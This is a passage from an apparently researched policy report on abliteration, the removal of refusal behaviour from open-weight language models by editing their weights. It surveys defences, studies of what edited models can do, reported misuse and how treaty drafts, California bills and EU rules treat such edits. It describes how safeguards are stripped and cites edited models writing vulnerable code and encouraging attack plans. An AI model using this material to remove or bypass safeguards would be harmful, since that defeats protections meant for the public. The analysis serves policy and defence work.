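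INSEP averaged 0.799 across the eight models, compared with 0.563 for the next-best defence and 0.469 for no defence. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it reduced average harm across the five attacks from 0.50 to 0.08. That model's MMLU score stayed the same, and its refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, from 5.1% to 6.4%. INSEP did less well on Mistral 7B, where it scored 0.629 and ART scored 0.614.

These are the best results for any defence in the comparison, but they come from the team that developed INSEP, and nobody else has tested it. The choice of attacks also favours it somewhat. One of the five starts the model's reply with compliant words, and INSEP is the only defence that trains against this. Its lead on Qwen 2.5 7B doesn't depend on that attack. Without it, INSEP scores about 0.85 and ART about 0.60, based on the published figures. A bigger concern is that the prompts used to attack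 the models largely overlapped with those used to train INSEP. Brugere and colleagues say that it also held up when the attacker used separate prompts. They didn't test every kind of attacker, and they say that INSEP makes attacks require more resources but don't claim that it makes them impossible. Young adds that developers should also test defences built around the refusal direction against optimisation-based edits.

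### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All these defences try to preserve refusal or make it harder to remove. Casper and colleagues describe filtering whole hazardous fields out of the pretraining data as a more durable safeguard. It limits the harm if a model loses its refusals anyway.

Filtering makes a model less useful, because a model that lacks knowledge of a hazardous field of biology can't help legitimate researchers in that field. Developers have to filter the data before pre-training, so filtering can't protect a model that has already been trained.

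There is little direct evidence about how models with safer pretraining respond to abliteration. Young cites a 2025 study by Agnihotri and colleagues that compared versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and found that the version pretrained with a full set of safety measures was the hardest to abliterate. This is encouraging, but the study covers only one small model and does not isolate the effect of removing hazardous knowledge.

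## What can an edited model do, and who uses one?

Removing a model's refusals doesn't add any knowledge to it. Whether an edited model succeeds at a task depends on whether it tries and on whether it is able to do the task. If $R$ is the share of requests that a model refuses and $S$ is its success rate on the others, the share of all requests on which it succeeds is

$$P = (1-R)\times S.$$

A fully effective edit brings $R$ down to 0, so $P$ rises to $S$. If the edit also damages the model, $S$ falls.

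### Willingness and ability

Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, measured both quantities in models that write code. They wanted programs with known security flaws, which can be used to train software that detects such flaws. They gave 70 safe programs to three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and asked for versions vulnerable to SQL injection, a common flaw that lets an attacker pass commands to a database through an ordinary input field. Each model attempted every program three times, before and after abliteration. Automated checkers examined the results, and two of the researchers reviewed everything a checker flagged.

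| Model and type of program | Refused before the edit | Succeeded before the edit | Succeeded after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, web applications | 0% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 3 billion parameters, short programs | 6.7% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, web applications | 73.3% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, short programs | 4.7% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| 14 billion parameters, web applications | 100% | 0% | 88.3% |
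| 14 billion parameters, short programs | 100% | 0% | 96.7% |

After the edit, all three models refused almost nothing. The largest had previously refused every request, so its replies couldn't show whether it was able to do the task. The smallest had rarely refused even before the edit, and it still failed at least half the time afterward, often because it copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part.

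Before the edit, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 26.7% of the requests about web applications and succeeded on about 81% of those, so the formula gives an overall success rate of $0.267 \times 0.81 \approx 0.22$. After the edit, it answered all of the requests and succeeded on 90%, which is close to its earlier success rate on the requests it answered.

This is good evidence that the edit exposed an existing ability, but only for one family of models and one well-known flaw. Carleo and colleagues also didn't test whether the altered programs still worked.

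David and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, studied defensive work, such as repairing insecure code. They ablated the refusal direction in three small Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) while the models ran, without editing the weights. The average score on 30 authorised security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the share of misuse requests that received an unsafe answer rose from 0.10 to 0.47.

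Before ablation, the models refused only 17% of the security tasks, so refusals could explain only a few of their failures. Removing a random direction raised the score to 0.47, so the small gain may have little to do with removing refusals. The increase in unsafe answers is much larger, but it comes from ten misuse requests per model. Roughly 3 of 30 answers were unsafe before ablation and 14 of 30 after. A variant that removed several directions scored 0.51 with no increase in unsafe answers.

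Fine-tuning had a much bigger effect. When David and Gervais trained the models on 240 examples of authorised security work, the score rose to 0.87, while unsafe answers rose only to 0.13. Part of that gain may come from the models learning what kind of answer scores well. On four repair tasks that the researchers checked by running the code, the pass rate rose from 0.25 to 0.50, which is one extra task. Still, the comparison suggests that making a model better at security work, and not just more willing to do it, requires training.

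### What else does the edit change?

Edited models mostly keep their general knowledge. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, edited 24 open-weight models with between 0.6 billion and about 1 trillion parameters. On a sample of questions from MMLU, a multi-subject exam, the largest drop was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no other model's score moved by more than 0.006. However, some of the models also kept nearly all their refusals, so those models' scores show only that an ineffective edit does little damage. Exam questions can also miss other losses. Editing tools usually try to limit damage by checking how far the first token of a model's replies has shifted, but Young found that this check did not limit the loss of capability.

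Abliteration can also affect decisions that have nothing to do with refusal. Fafuła asked a Gemma 4 model, a Qwen 3 model and an edited version of each to predict whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. The four models made 21,600 predictions in total from the same briefing material. The unedited models never refused, yet the edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both edited models also used fewer words that express uncertainty.

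After editing, stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by an average of 0.008 in Gemma and rose by an average of 0.109 in Qwen. Neither edited model had any real skill at predicting the market. Both could still follow instructions, although the edited Gemma was somewhat less specific about what would change its answer.

Both edited models came from the same editor, whose exact procedure isn't public. The task was in Polish and gave the models only one role to play. Fafuła also didn't test an edit along a random direction for comparison, so the shift might come from disturbing the weights in any direction. In either case, people who use an edited model to make decisions have the same reason for caution.

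A downloaded copy can differ from the original in more than its weights. The edited Gemma came with an outdated file for formatting prompts, which garbled the instructions in Fafuła's first run. Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the official file.

Some people want edited models because they expect them to be free of political censorship. China requires public AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values", and several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers. Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's legislature, tested this expectation in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* by comparing a Qwen model and one from the American company NVIDIA with abliterated versions of each. The models judged paired statements about Taiwan's status and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. A score of $-1$ meant consistent agreement with Beijing's position, and $+1$ meant consistent agreement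 with the position of the Republic of China (Taiwan).

The edit removed all of Qwen's refusals to discuss 1989 and raised its score by 0.21 to 0.34, depending on the language and script. But the edited model still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, whether Ko asked in English or in either form of written Chinese. In NVIDIA's model, the edit changed the score by at most 0.06, far less than the choice of script did. Before the edit, the model scored $+0.58$ in the Traditional characters that people use in Taiwan and $+0.05$ in the Simplified characters of mainland China.

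The comparison between original and edited models doesn't depend on Ko's choice of Taiwan's constitution as the reference for correct answers, which Beijing would dispute. Abliteration can make a model talk about a subject without changing most of what it learned about that subject. A four-sentence system prompt worked better here, raising the edited Qwen's score to at least $+0.93$.

### How many edited models are there?

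Hugging Face, a website where people share open models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The report adds that abliterated models on the site outnumber those whose safeguards people removed in other ways, citing NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security and based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

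A tenfold rise in listings doesn't mean ten times as many distinct models or users. Young's study alone added 41 listings, all edited versions of nine models. People also upload the same edited model several times in different compressed sizes, and a listing doesn't show whether anyone runs the model. But the count also misses edited models that people keep private, and ablation done only while a model runs.

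The number of well-known models that already have a public version without refusals is a better guide to availability. Young found such a version for nine of the ten models in the study. Young tested only some of these versions, so they may not all work well, but most people who want an uncensored copy of a popular model probably don't need to make one.

Making an edited model has also become easier. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job once took a senior data scientist and that anyone with a \$400 laptop can now do it. A laptop that cheap can run only fairly small models, which limits what the edited model can do.

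A hosted service lets people use an edited model without a powerful computer or any knowledge of editing. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* summarises a TechCrunch report from September 2026 about a company that offers edited models, including a version of GLM-5.3, through a web browser or a programming interface. Because the company runs the models itself, it can filter requests and close accounts, controls that a developer gives up by publishing weights. It lets customers set up their own filters and is working on ways to prevent violence, but it had no robust identity checks when the report appeared.

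### What do people use them for?

The evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News mentions users of X who said they had generated pornography with abliterated models. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. A user on a cybercrime forum wanted help with scam calls, and another recommended a tool for removing refusals.

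None of these cases shows that an edited model enabled a crime that would otherwise have failed. The chat-room claim doesn't establish that the model was abliterated. People have also used ordinary chatbots to plan mass violence, despite their safeguards. But the lack of better evidence isn't very reassuring, because edited models run on users' own computers, where developers can't see what users ask the models.

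Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worries more about the encouragement abliterated models give than about the information. In his experience, some of them respond enthusiastically to a plan for a bomb, which could push an isolated person further. Fafuła suggests that the optimism about stocks might reflect a more general positivity, which would fit Hunter's account. That link is speculative, since nobody has tested it outside finance.

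In late April 2026, NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that it was frightening how readily available such software was "on kind of the black market", and that people could use it to build weapons of mass destruction. Most of these models are actually on a public website, where anyone can download them. His claim about weapons depends on what information the underlying model contains, and a demonstration that a model will answer doesn't show that its answer would work.

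Edited models have legitimate uses too. Schwartz mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Hunter says police may use such models to simulate terrorist attacks. Security testers need a model that will attack a system when its owner has given permission, but telling the model about the permission doesn't reliably prevent refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that stating authorisation may even increase them. When David and Gervais added such a statement, refusals of security tasks fell from 17% to 11%, but removing a random direction had the same effect.

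Hadetskyi and colleagues at the security firm Cracken AI argue that the edit doesn't have to remove every refusal. They edited Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, to help with cybersecurity while keeping its other safeguards. On their own test prompts, refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%, and the model still refused all requests for explicit content. The edit was more selective than the usual one, but it also weakened safeguards the firm meant to keep, with refusals falling to 44% for privacy violations and 56% for illegal goods. On prompts from public benchmarks, refusals of cybercrime requests fell only from 88% to 51%. All these figures are approximate because the team counted refusals by matching phrases.

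The hosted service's co-founder, who gave only the name Devon, made a similar argument, saying that defenders have to "move as fast as possible" and can do so by modelling how attackers behave. Some security firms told TechCrunch that they find such tools valuable, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. According to SC Media, Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them to cause harm.

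Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for automating abliteration, defended the practice to NPR, saying that an AI model is a tool for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that criminals will use it as they use other tools. He also objects to a "very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable, and fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He is working to keep his tool available even if hosting sites take down abliterated models.

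His objection to a few companies setting the rules has some merit. Models do refuse harmless requests, and the original Qwen refused some of Ko's questions about a well-documented massacre. The comparison with a search engine is weaker, because the edited models in Carleo and colleagues' study wrote new vulnerable code instead of retrieving existing code. Ko's results also show that removing refusals does not free users from a developer's other choices.

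### How capable is the underlying model?

If the edit mainly exposes abilities a model already has, the risk depends on which models people edit. Thousands of edited copies of small, old models may matter less than one edited model that can reliably write working attacks.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the British government commissioned, put open-weight models less than a year behind the most advanced closed models in capability, according to WXXI News. In May 2026, the most advanced closed models included Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were becoming good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. If the gap stays under a year, open-weight models will reach that level by about spring 2027. Removing refusals would then expose much more dangerous abilities than it does in the small models researchers have mostly tested.

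However, one figure for the gap can't describe every field. A developer that filters hazardous biology out of the training data might release a model that is close to the frontier in programming but far behind it in designing pathogens. Users also need expensive hardware to run the largest models, unless someone else hosts them.

Security researchers told NPR that the gap between closed and open-weight models may give defenders an advantage. Companies can use the strongest closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have open-weight models good enough to exploit them. This advantage lasts only as long as the gap does and protects only systems repaired in time.

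## Do existing legal definitions of AI training cover these edits?

No treaty limits AI training yet, but there are drafts, such as the one Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Under its definitions, some edits that remove refusals are training and others probably aren't. The distinction makes little practical difference, because all of these edits use far too little compute for the draft's controls to apply. California and the European Union have also written rules about modified models. Of these texts, only a California bill that the governor vetoed expressly mentions removing safeguards.

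### What the draft treaty calls a training run

Article II of the draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play, curriculum training (which orders the training material, usually from easy to hard) and "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses for a process, such as the step size in gradient descent. *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It, part of a closely related draft, has the same definition.

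To count as training, a process must therefore optimise the parameters, and do so by searching or learning. A direct formula for removing refusals probably fails the second condition, because it involves no search and the only step that could be called learning doesn't adjust the AI's parameters. That step is the calculation of the refusal direction, which could be called learning because it uses data and because statisticians sometimes build simple classifiers from the difference between two averages.

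Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters read a term in its context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Both also favour this reading. The draft's examples all involve repeated adjustment or trial. The treaty's purpose is to prevent artificial superintelligence, and removing a model's refusals does little to bring that closer.

Applying the formula to the best of several candidate directions is harder to classify. In ordinary English, trying several options and keeping the best one is a search. Scher and colleagues' definition doesn't require the results of one round to guide the next, so a strict inspector could call this a training run.

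The definition more clearly covers an automated search over an edit's settings. Each attempt produces new weights, much like a hyperparameter search that updates parameters. Even a small search, such as a hundred attempts with ten settings, can be one of the "other search/learning methods". The draft's example mentions only large-scale searches, but the examples follow the word "including", so the list isn't exhaustive.

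Optimising the weight matrices numerically is a training run, since it uses gradients to adjust the parameters. An edit that uses gradient descent only to find the refusal direction, and then changes the weights with a formula, seems to count as one too. An operator could object that the gradients never optimised the AI's parameters, but the draft counts hyperparameter searches, which also improve the parameters indirectly.

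Adding or subtracting a task vector is probably not a training run, though the fine-tuning that produced the vector was one. Ablation while the model runs is not one either, because it does not change the stored parameters.

### Why the classification hardly matters

Article IV bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and post-training runs above $10^{23}$ FLOP. Post-training means any training run after a model's pre-training, including all further training of models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues set a lower limit for post-training because developers have already released the weights of many powerful models. They think it is too late to stop people from using these models, but still feasible to prevent "large modifications" to them through post-training.

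The draft measures the size of a modification by its compute, not by how much the model's behaviour changes. Anyone may do a training run below $10^{22}$ FLOP without oversight or approval, and *Article IV* in If Anyone Builds It has the same rule. The compute used to train the original model doesn't count towards a later run. If it did, even a tiny fine-tune of a large model would exceed the limit.

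A rough estimate shows how far below the limit these edits are. The figures that follow are simple arithmetic, not published measurements. At about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, running a model with 70 billion parameters on 256 prompts of 50 tokens each, as many prompts as Arditi and colleagues used for their averages, costs

$$2 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 256 \times 50 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{15} \text{ FLOP}.$$

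The draft's oversight begins at a level

$$\frac{10^{22}}{1.8 \times 10^{15}} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{6}$$

times higher, or more than five million times. Changing the matrices afterwards adds almost nothing to the total. The draft measures computing capacity in units of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip that performs at most 989 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a single H100 would process the prompts in about two seconds. Scher and colleagues calculate that a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP would take 16 of these chips about a week.

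Repeated trials don't close the gap. An operator would have to repeat the whole calculation more than five million times to reach the limit. A search costs more per attempt, because the software has to test each edited model. Suppose it makes 100 attempts and tests each one on 1,000 prompts, with 1,000 tokens of text per prompt. For the same model, this costs

$$100 \times 1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 2 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) = 1.4 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP},$$

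which is still about 700 times below the limit. With a trillion parameters, all of them in use for every token, the same search would cost $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or a fiftieth of the limit.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't be a sensible solution. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a limit of $10^{15}$ FLOP would apply to a student who trained a model with 100 million parameters on 2 million tokens. That limit also wouldn't cover the direct formula, which probably isn't a training run at any size. The draft does let a technical body propose lowering the threshold, and the body's director can make urgent changes immediately, but these lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, approves them.

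The draft's rules on chips don't cover these edits either. They require monitoring for any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, so an operator can edit it on a much smaller machine. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2,000 gigabytes at the same precision and would need a monitored cluster. But the monitoring is meant to detect prohibited activities such as large-scale training, and this edit isn't one of them.

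### The draft's other definition, and its limits on research

Article II separately defines "methods used to create frontier models". The definition covers architectures, training algorithms, data curation and post-training, among other things, but excludes methods, such as prompting, that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged. That exclusion can apply to ablation done while the model runs, but not to a permanent edit, whether the edit came from a formula or from a search.

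The term doesn't appear again in the draft's operative articles, so it doesn't prohibit or allow anything, though it might seem to cover the direct formula. Scher and colleagues may have intended the term for the research restrictions in Article VIII, which use different words.

Those restrictions apply only to research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. They cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training that could take place outside monitored facilities, and improvements in AI chips. A new way to remove refusals normally does none of this. Research on transferring reasoning skills with task vectors, such as Zbeeb and colleagues' work, is more likely to be restricted because it could reduce the compute needed to make a model more capable.

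One clause mentions training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". Abliteration stays under the thresholds only because it requires little computation. Nobody designed it to evade them, since no such treaty exists. A division of the technical body could change the categories of restricted research, but broadening the article's basic purpose would require a formal amendment.

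Article XIII lets the technical body test models that come from declared training. Small runs need no declaration, so the article wouldn't normally apply to an edited model. But Scher and colleagues want the body to track new ways to get better performance out of old models, such as prompting. It should also track edits that remove refusals, because refusals can hide a model's abilities.

These omissions make sense if the treaty's only aim is to prevent superintelligence. Scher and colleagues deliberately let people keep using existing models because they didn't think those models could contribute much to building one. But they also hope to win support from governments that worry more about misuse, and the draft doesn't protect those governments against edits to models that are already public.

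### SB 1047: responsibility for copies that others modify

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which mentioned removing safeguards, passed both houses that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the bill as failed.

The bill defined a post-training modification as a change to a model's capabilities "by any means". Its examples included fine-tuning, giving the model access to tools and "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior". The phrase "by any means" avoids the question of whether abliteration is learning. The safeguards example avoids most arguments about whether removing refusals changes a model's capabilities or only whether it uses them.

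The bill applied to "covered models", which were mostly models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP at a cost of over \$100 million. It extended some duties to "covered model derivatives", which included copies with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning". That clause set no minimum compute, so even a two-second edit could produce a covered model derivative.

However, the words "unrelated to fine-tuning" might have been hard to apply consistently. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". An operator who runs a model on 256 prompts and uses the results to change its weights is arguably fine-tuning it under that definition. Someone who downloads the refusal direction and applies the formula uses no data, so the same edited weights might have counted as fine-tuned in one case and not in the other.

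A separate clause covered fine-tuned copies made with up to $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at a cost of more than \$10 million. Read literally, it excluded cheaper fine-tunes, which was probably a drafting mistake. A developer could therefore have argued that an abliterated copy was a fine-tuned copy that cost too little to count as a derivative. A court might well have rejected that argument, because accepting it would have made the express mention of removing safeguards almost pointless. A treaty that copied the bill's wording should still correct this clause.

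Someone who removed a model's refusals by editing its weights would have had no duties under SB 1047. According to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a person who used less than \$10 million of compute to fine-tune an existing covered model was not a developer under the bill. The amendment was meant to protect open-source developers. The bill also didn't treat people as developers for changing a model's weights by means other than fine-tuning.

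The original developer would have had to protect the copies it controlled against unsafe post-training modifications, and explain in a written safety protocol how its tests assessed the risks of such modifications. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the bill in a database of AI laws, also sets out the duties that would have applied at release. The developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, which meant mass casualties, at least \$500 million of damage from certain causes, or something comparably serious. It couldn't have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm.

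These release duties also covered copies outside the developer's control, so a company that wanted to publish a model's weights would have had to consider what the model could do after strangers removed its refusals. An earlier version of the bill was more explicit. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, a dangerous capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model.

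This was the most direct response to abliteration in any of these texts, but it would have covered few of the models that people were editing. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about $5 \times 10^{24}$. The bill's main threshold was at least 20 times either figure.

### SB 53: modifications as part of a total

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It requires developers of the most powerful models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, and also uses a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that this total includes both the original training and later fine-tuning or modifications.

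Modifications therefore matter mainly for deciding whether a model is large enough for the law to apply. Counting their compute prevents a developer from avoiding the law by splitting a large training project into stages, but it does not address edits that take almost no compute. Adding $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP to a model that took $10^{26}$ FLOP to train raises the total by about two parts in a hundred billion.

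If the original model is above the threshold, an edited copy presumably is too, because it contains the results of the same training. But the law's duties apply to those who train frontier models, and someone who downloads one and edits it in two seconds hasn't trained it in any ordinary sense.

The original developer may still have to consider edited copies. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to serious harm. If publishing the weights counts as deployment, a developer could reasonably include the removal of refusals when assessing that risk. But the definition doesn't mention this, and SB 1047 stated the duty much more clearly.

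Another California law might apply to editors. The legislative digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) describes an existing law that requires developers of generative AI made available to Californians to publish documentation about their training data. The law also applies to a "substantial modification" of such a system. Someone who published an abliterated model might have to comply, but describing the training data would not restore the model's refusals.

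### The European Union: compute or a change in risk?

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

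If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for models with systemic risk (broadly, the most powerful ones) and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for others. Even the lower threshold, about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, is nearly 19 million times the compute in the earlier estimate.

The edit falls even further below the threshold set by the one-third rule. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so the threshold is about $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The edit uses roughly one billionth of that.

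The argument for covering abliteration relies on the words "systemic risk". Removing refusals may hardly change what a model knows, but it could significantly raise the risk that someone uses it to cause large-scale harm. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes a case-by-case assessment of whether a change is significant, with a presumption that it is above one-third. That presumption doesn't make all smaller changes insignificant, so an authority could argue that an editor who removed a powerful model's safeguards had become a provider.

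The European Commission seems to take a narrower view. Under its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" the modification exceeds the one-third threshold. That reads like a firm requirement that would exclude every edit discussed here. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court could interpret the Act differently, but for now an editor has little reason to expect provider duties. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, few modifications are likely to meet the threshold now, though more may later.

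If an editor did become a provider, their duties would depend on the model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification. However, someone who modified a model with systemic risk would have to meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. Those duties would be heavy for a hobbyist, which may be one reason the threshold is high.

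Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the threshold for creating a new model applies only to downstream modifiers. Anything the original provider does to its own model, including fine-tuning, is part of that model's lifecycle. A company that weakened its own model's refusals would therefore remain responsible for the result, while an outsider who made the same change would probably have no provider duties. If the model has systemic risk, the original provider must also assess and mitigate that risk, which could include the chance that others will remove the model's safeguards.

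The table shows how far each text reaches.

| Text | The edit | The edited model | The editor | The original developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Search and optimisation count as training but are too small for oversight; a direct formula probably doesn't count | No specific rule | No duties | Duties for its own large training runs, but not for others' edits |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, as removing safeguards | Yes, if the original was a covered model, though the fine-tuning clause is unclear | No duties for a low-compute edit | Yes, including reasonable care over derivatives |
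| SB 53 | Only as a negligible addition to total compute | Probably, if the original exceeded $10^{26}$ FLOP, but with no specific rule | Probably no duties | Yes for its own model, with no express duty about others' edits |
| EU guidelines | Not under the compute test; arguably under the systemic-risk test | Only if the change is significant | Only if the change is significant | Yes for its own model, including risk mitigation if the model has systemic risk |

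## Must the exemption exclude safety-relevant edits?

Whether a treaty should let people remove a model's refusals depends on what the treaty is for. A non-learning exemption that permits such edits would be a serious loophole in some treaties but make almost no difference in others.

The case for closing the loophole has four premises:

1. The treaty relies on safeguards stored in models' weights.
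2. People can remove those safeguards by editing the weights without any learning.
3. An exemption worded by method, for changes made without learning, permits such edits.
4. No other control replaces the safeguard that the edit removes.

The exemption must exclude safety-relevant edits, meaning weight changes that materially weaken a safeguard, whatever method produced them. Drafters would then have to judge a weight change by its effect as well as its method.

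This reconstruction combines findings about weight editing with common concerns about open-weight models, and nobody appears to have published it in this form.

### Does the treaty need models to refuse?

If every open-weight model lost its refusals, a treaty that only limits how capable AI can become would work as well as before. Inspectors would still be watching the large chip clusters, the limits on training would still apply, and no model would have learned anything new.

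Scher and colleagues' draft is mostly a treaty of this kind. Its first article commits governments not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and its limits on training, chips and research all serve that aim. Scher and colleagues say that a halt would also reduce misuse by stopping developers from building more dangerous models, but they don't count on existing models to refuse.

Many other proposals also base their rules on training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, with suggested thresholds from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP. Removing a model's refusals doesn't move it across such a threshold.

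A treaty like this could still come to depend on refusals if using models became dangerous enough. Scher and colleagues write that if a model could cause catastrophic harm through inference alone, governments would have to control inference as well as training. If an open-weight model could do much of the research needed to build a superintelligence, an edit that removed its refusal to do so would undermine the treaty. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter, and they left out controls on inference, which they expected to be more invasive. Their judgement about capability needs rechecking as models improve.

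A treaty can also rely on refusals without its drafters noticing, because refusals can easily affect tests of capability, though they shouldn't. The campaign group PauseAI proposes to allow deployment only if a model has no dangerous capabilities. Scholefield and colleagues found that many proposals would use evaluation results to decide whether a developer may deploy a model or develop it further. An evaluator who saw only the refusals of the largest model in Carleo and colleagues' experiment might have wrongly concluded that it couldn't write vulnerable code.

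Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. The first claim holds only if the model was trying to pass. Evaluators can address this by removing the model's refusals before they test it. Anyone who later makes the same edit then exposes nothing the evaluators haven't seen, so the approval doesn't depend on the model's refusals. A treaty of this kind should allow evaluators to make safety-relevant edits.

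### A treaty that depends on safeguards

Other treaties might let a developer deploy a powerful model only with approved safeguards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists, among the rules that states might want to verify, a requirement that developers reduce the risks of frontier models before deploying them on a large scale. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose that developers release open-weight models only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks.

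Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that knows a lot about dangerous pathogens. An authority approves the release because it finds that the model refuses 99% of harmful requests. The next day, somebody uses the direct formula to make and publish a copy that refuses only 2% of them. All four premises are true in this case. The authority relied on refusals, a calculation removed them, the exemption permits the calculation, and nobody can put filters on other people's computers.

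The answer depends largely on whether the original approval also covers the edited copy. If the exemption means only that the editor hasn't carried out a training run, the copy may still need its own approval. If it means that changes without learning don't create a new model, the copy needs no new approval. Drafters have a good reason to choose the broader wording, because a company that shrinks an approved model to fit on a phone wouldn't have to apply again. But if they choose it, they need to exclude safety-relevant edits from the exemption.

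A sceptic could reply that the authority had already made a mistake by treating refusals as a safeguard in a model that anyone can edit, when it knew that a short calculation can remove them. Casper and colleagues say that evaluators need to test deliberately tampered models to judge the risks of releasing weights. An authority that did this would probably not have approved the pathogen model. With better tests, the treaty would rely less on refusals, so the exemption would matter less.

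This argument is mostly right, but it would lead to a very strict policy. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make harmful changes take more work. An authority that disregarded removable safeguards would have to block every open release of a model with dangerous knowledge. Some governments will probably accept refusals as partial protection, since they stop people who don't know how to remove them or don't bother. If a treaty's drafters accept this too, they have a reason to forbid publishing copies of a model with its refusals removed.

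### Small training runs

Narrowing an exemption puts an activity back under the ordinary rules, which helps only if those rules restrict it. The rules in Scher and colleagues' draft would let people remove refusals freely even if every weight edit counted as training, because the runs would be so small.

They could also do it by fine-tuning. Suppose an operator trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. At about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, this takes

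$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^7 = 4.2 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP},$$

or about one 2,400th of the level at which the draft's oversight begins. This is training by any definition, but nobody has to report it. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Even a complete ban on removing refusals by formula would achieve little by itself, because operators would switch to fine-tuning, which takes more work but is still cheap. To protect refusals, a treaty has to restrict their removal by any method, including by training runs that are otherwise too small to regulate.

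### Failed edits and base models

Edits don't always work, as Young found with one Gemma model. The Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy describes abliteration as uncertain for the largest models and says it can often make them perform worse.

The argument doesn't need every edit to succeed, though, because one good copy can supply everyone who wants it. If 20 people tried independently and each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is

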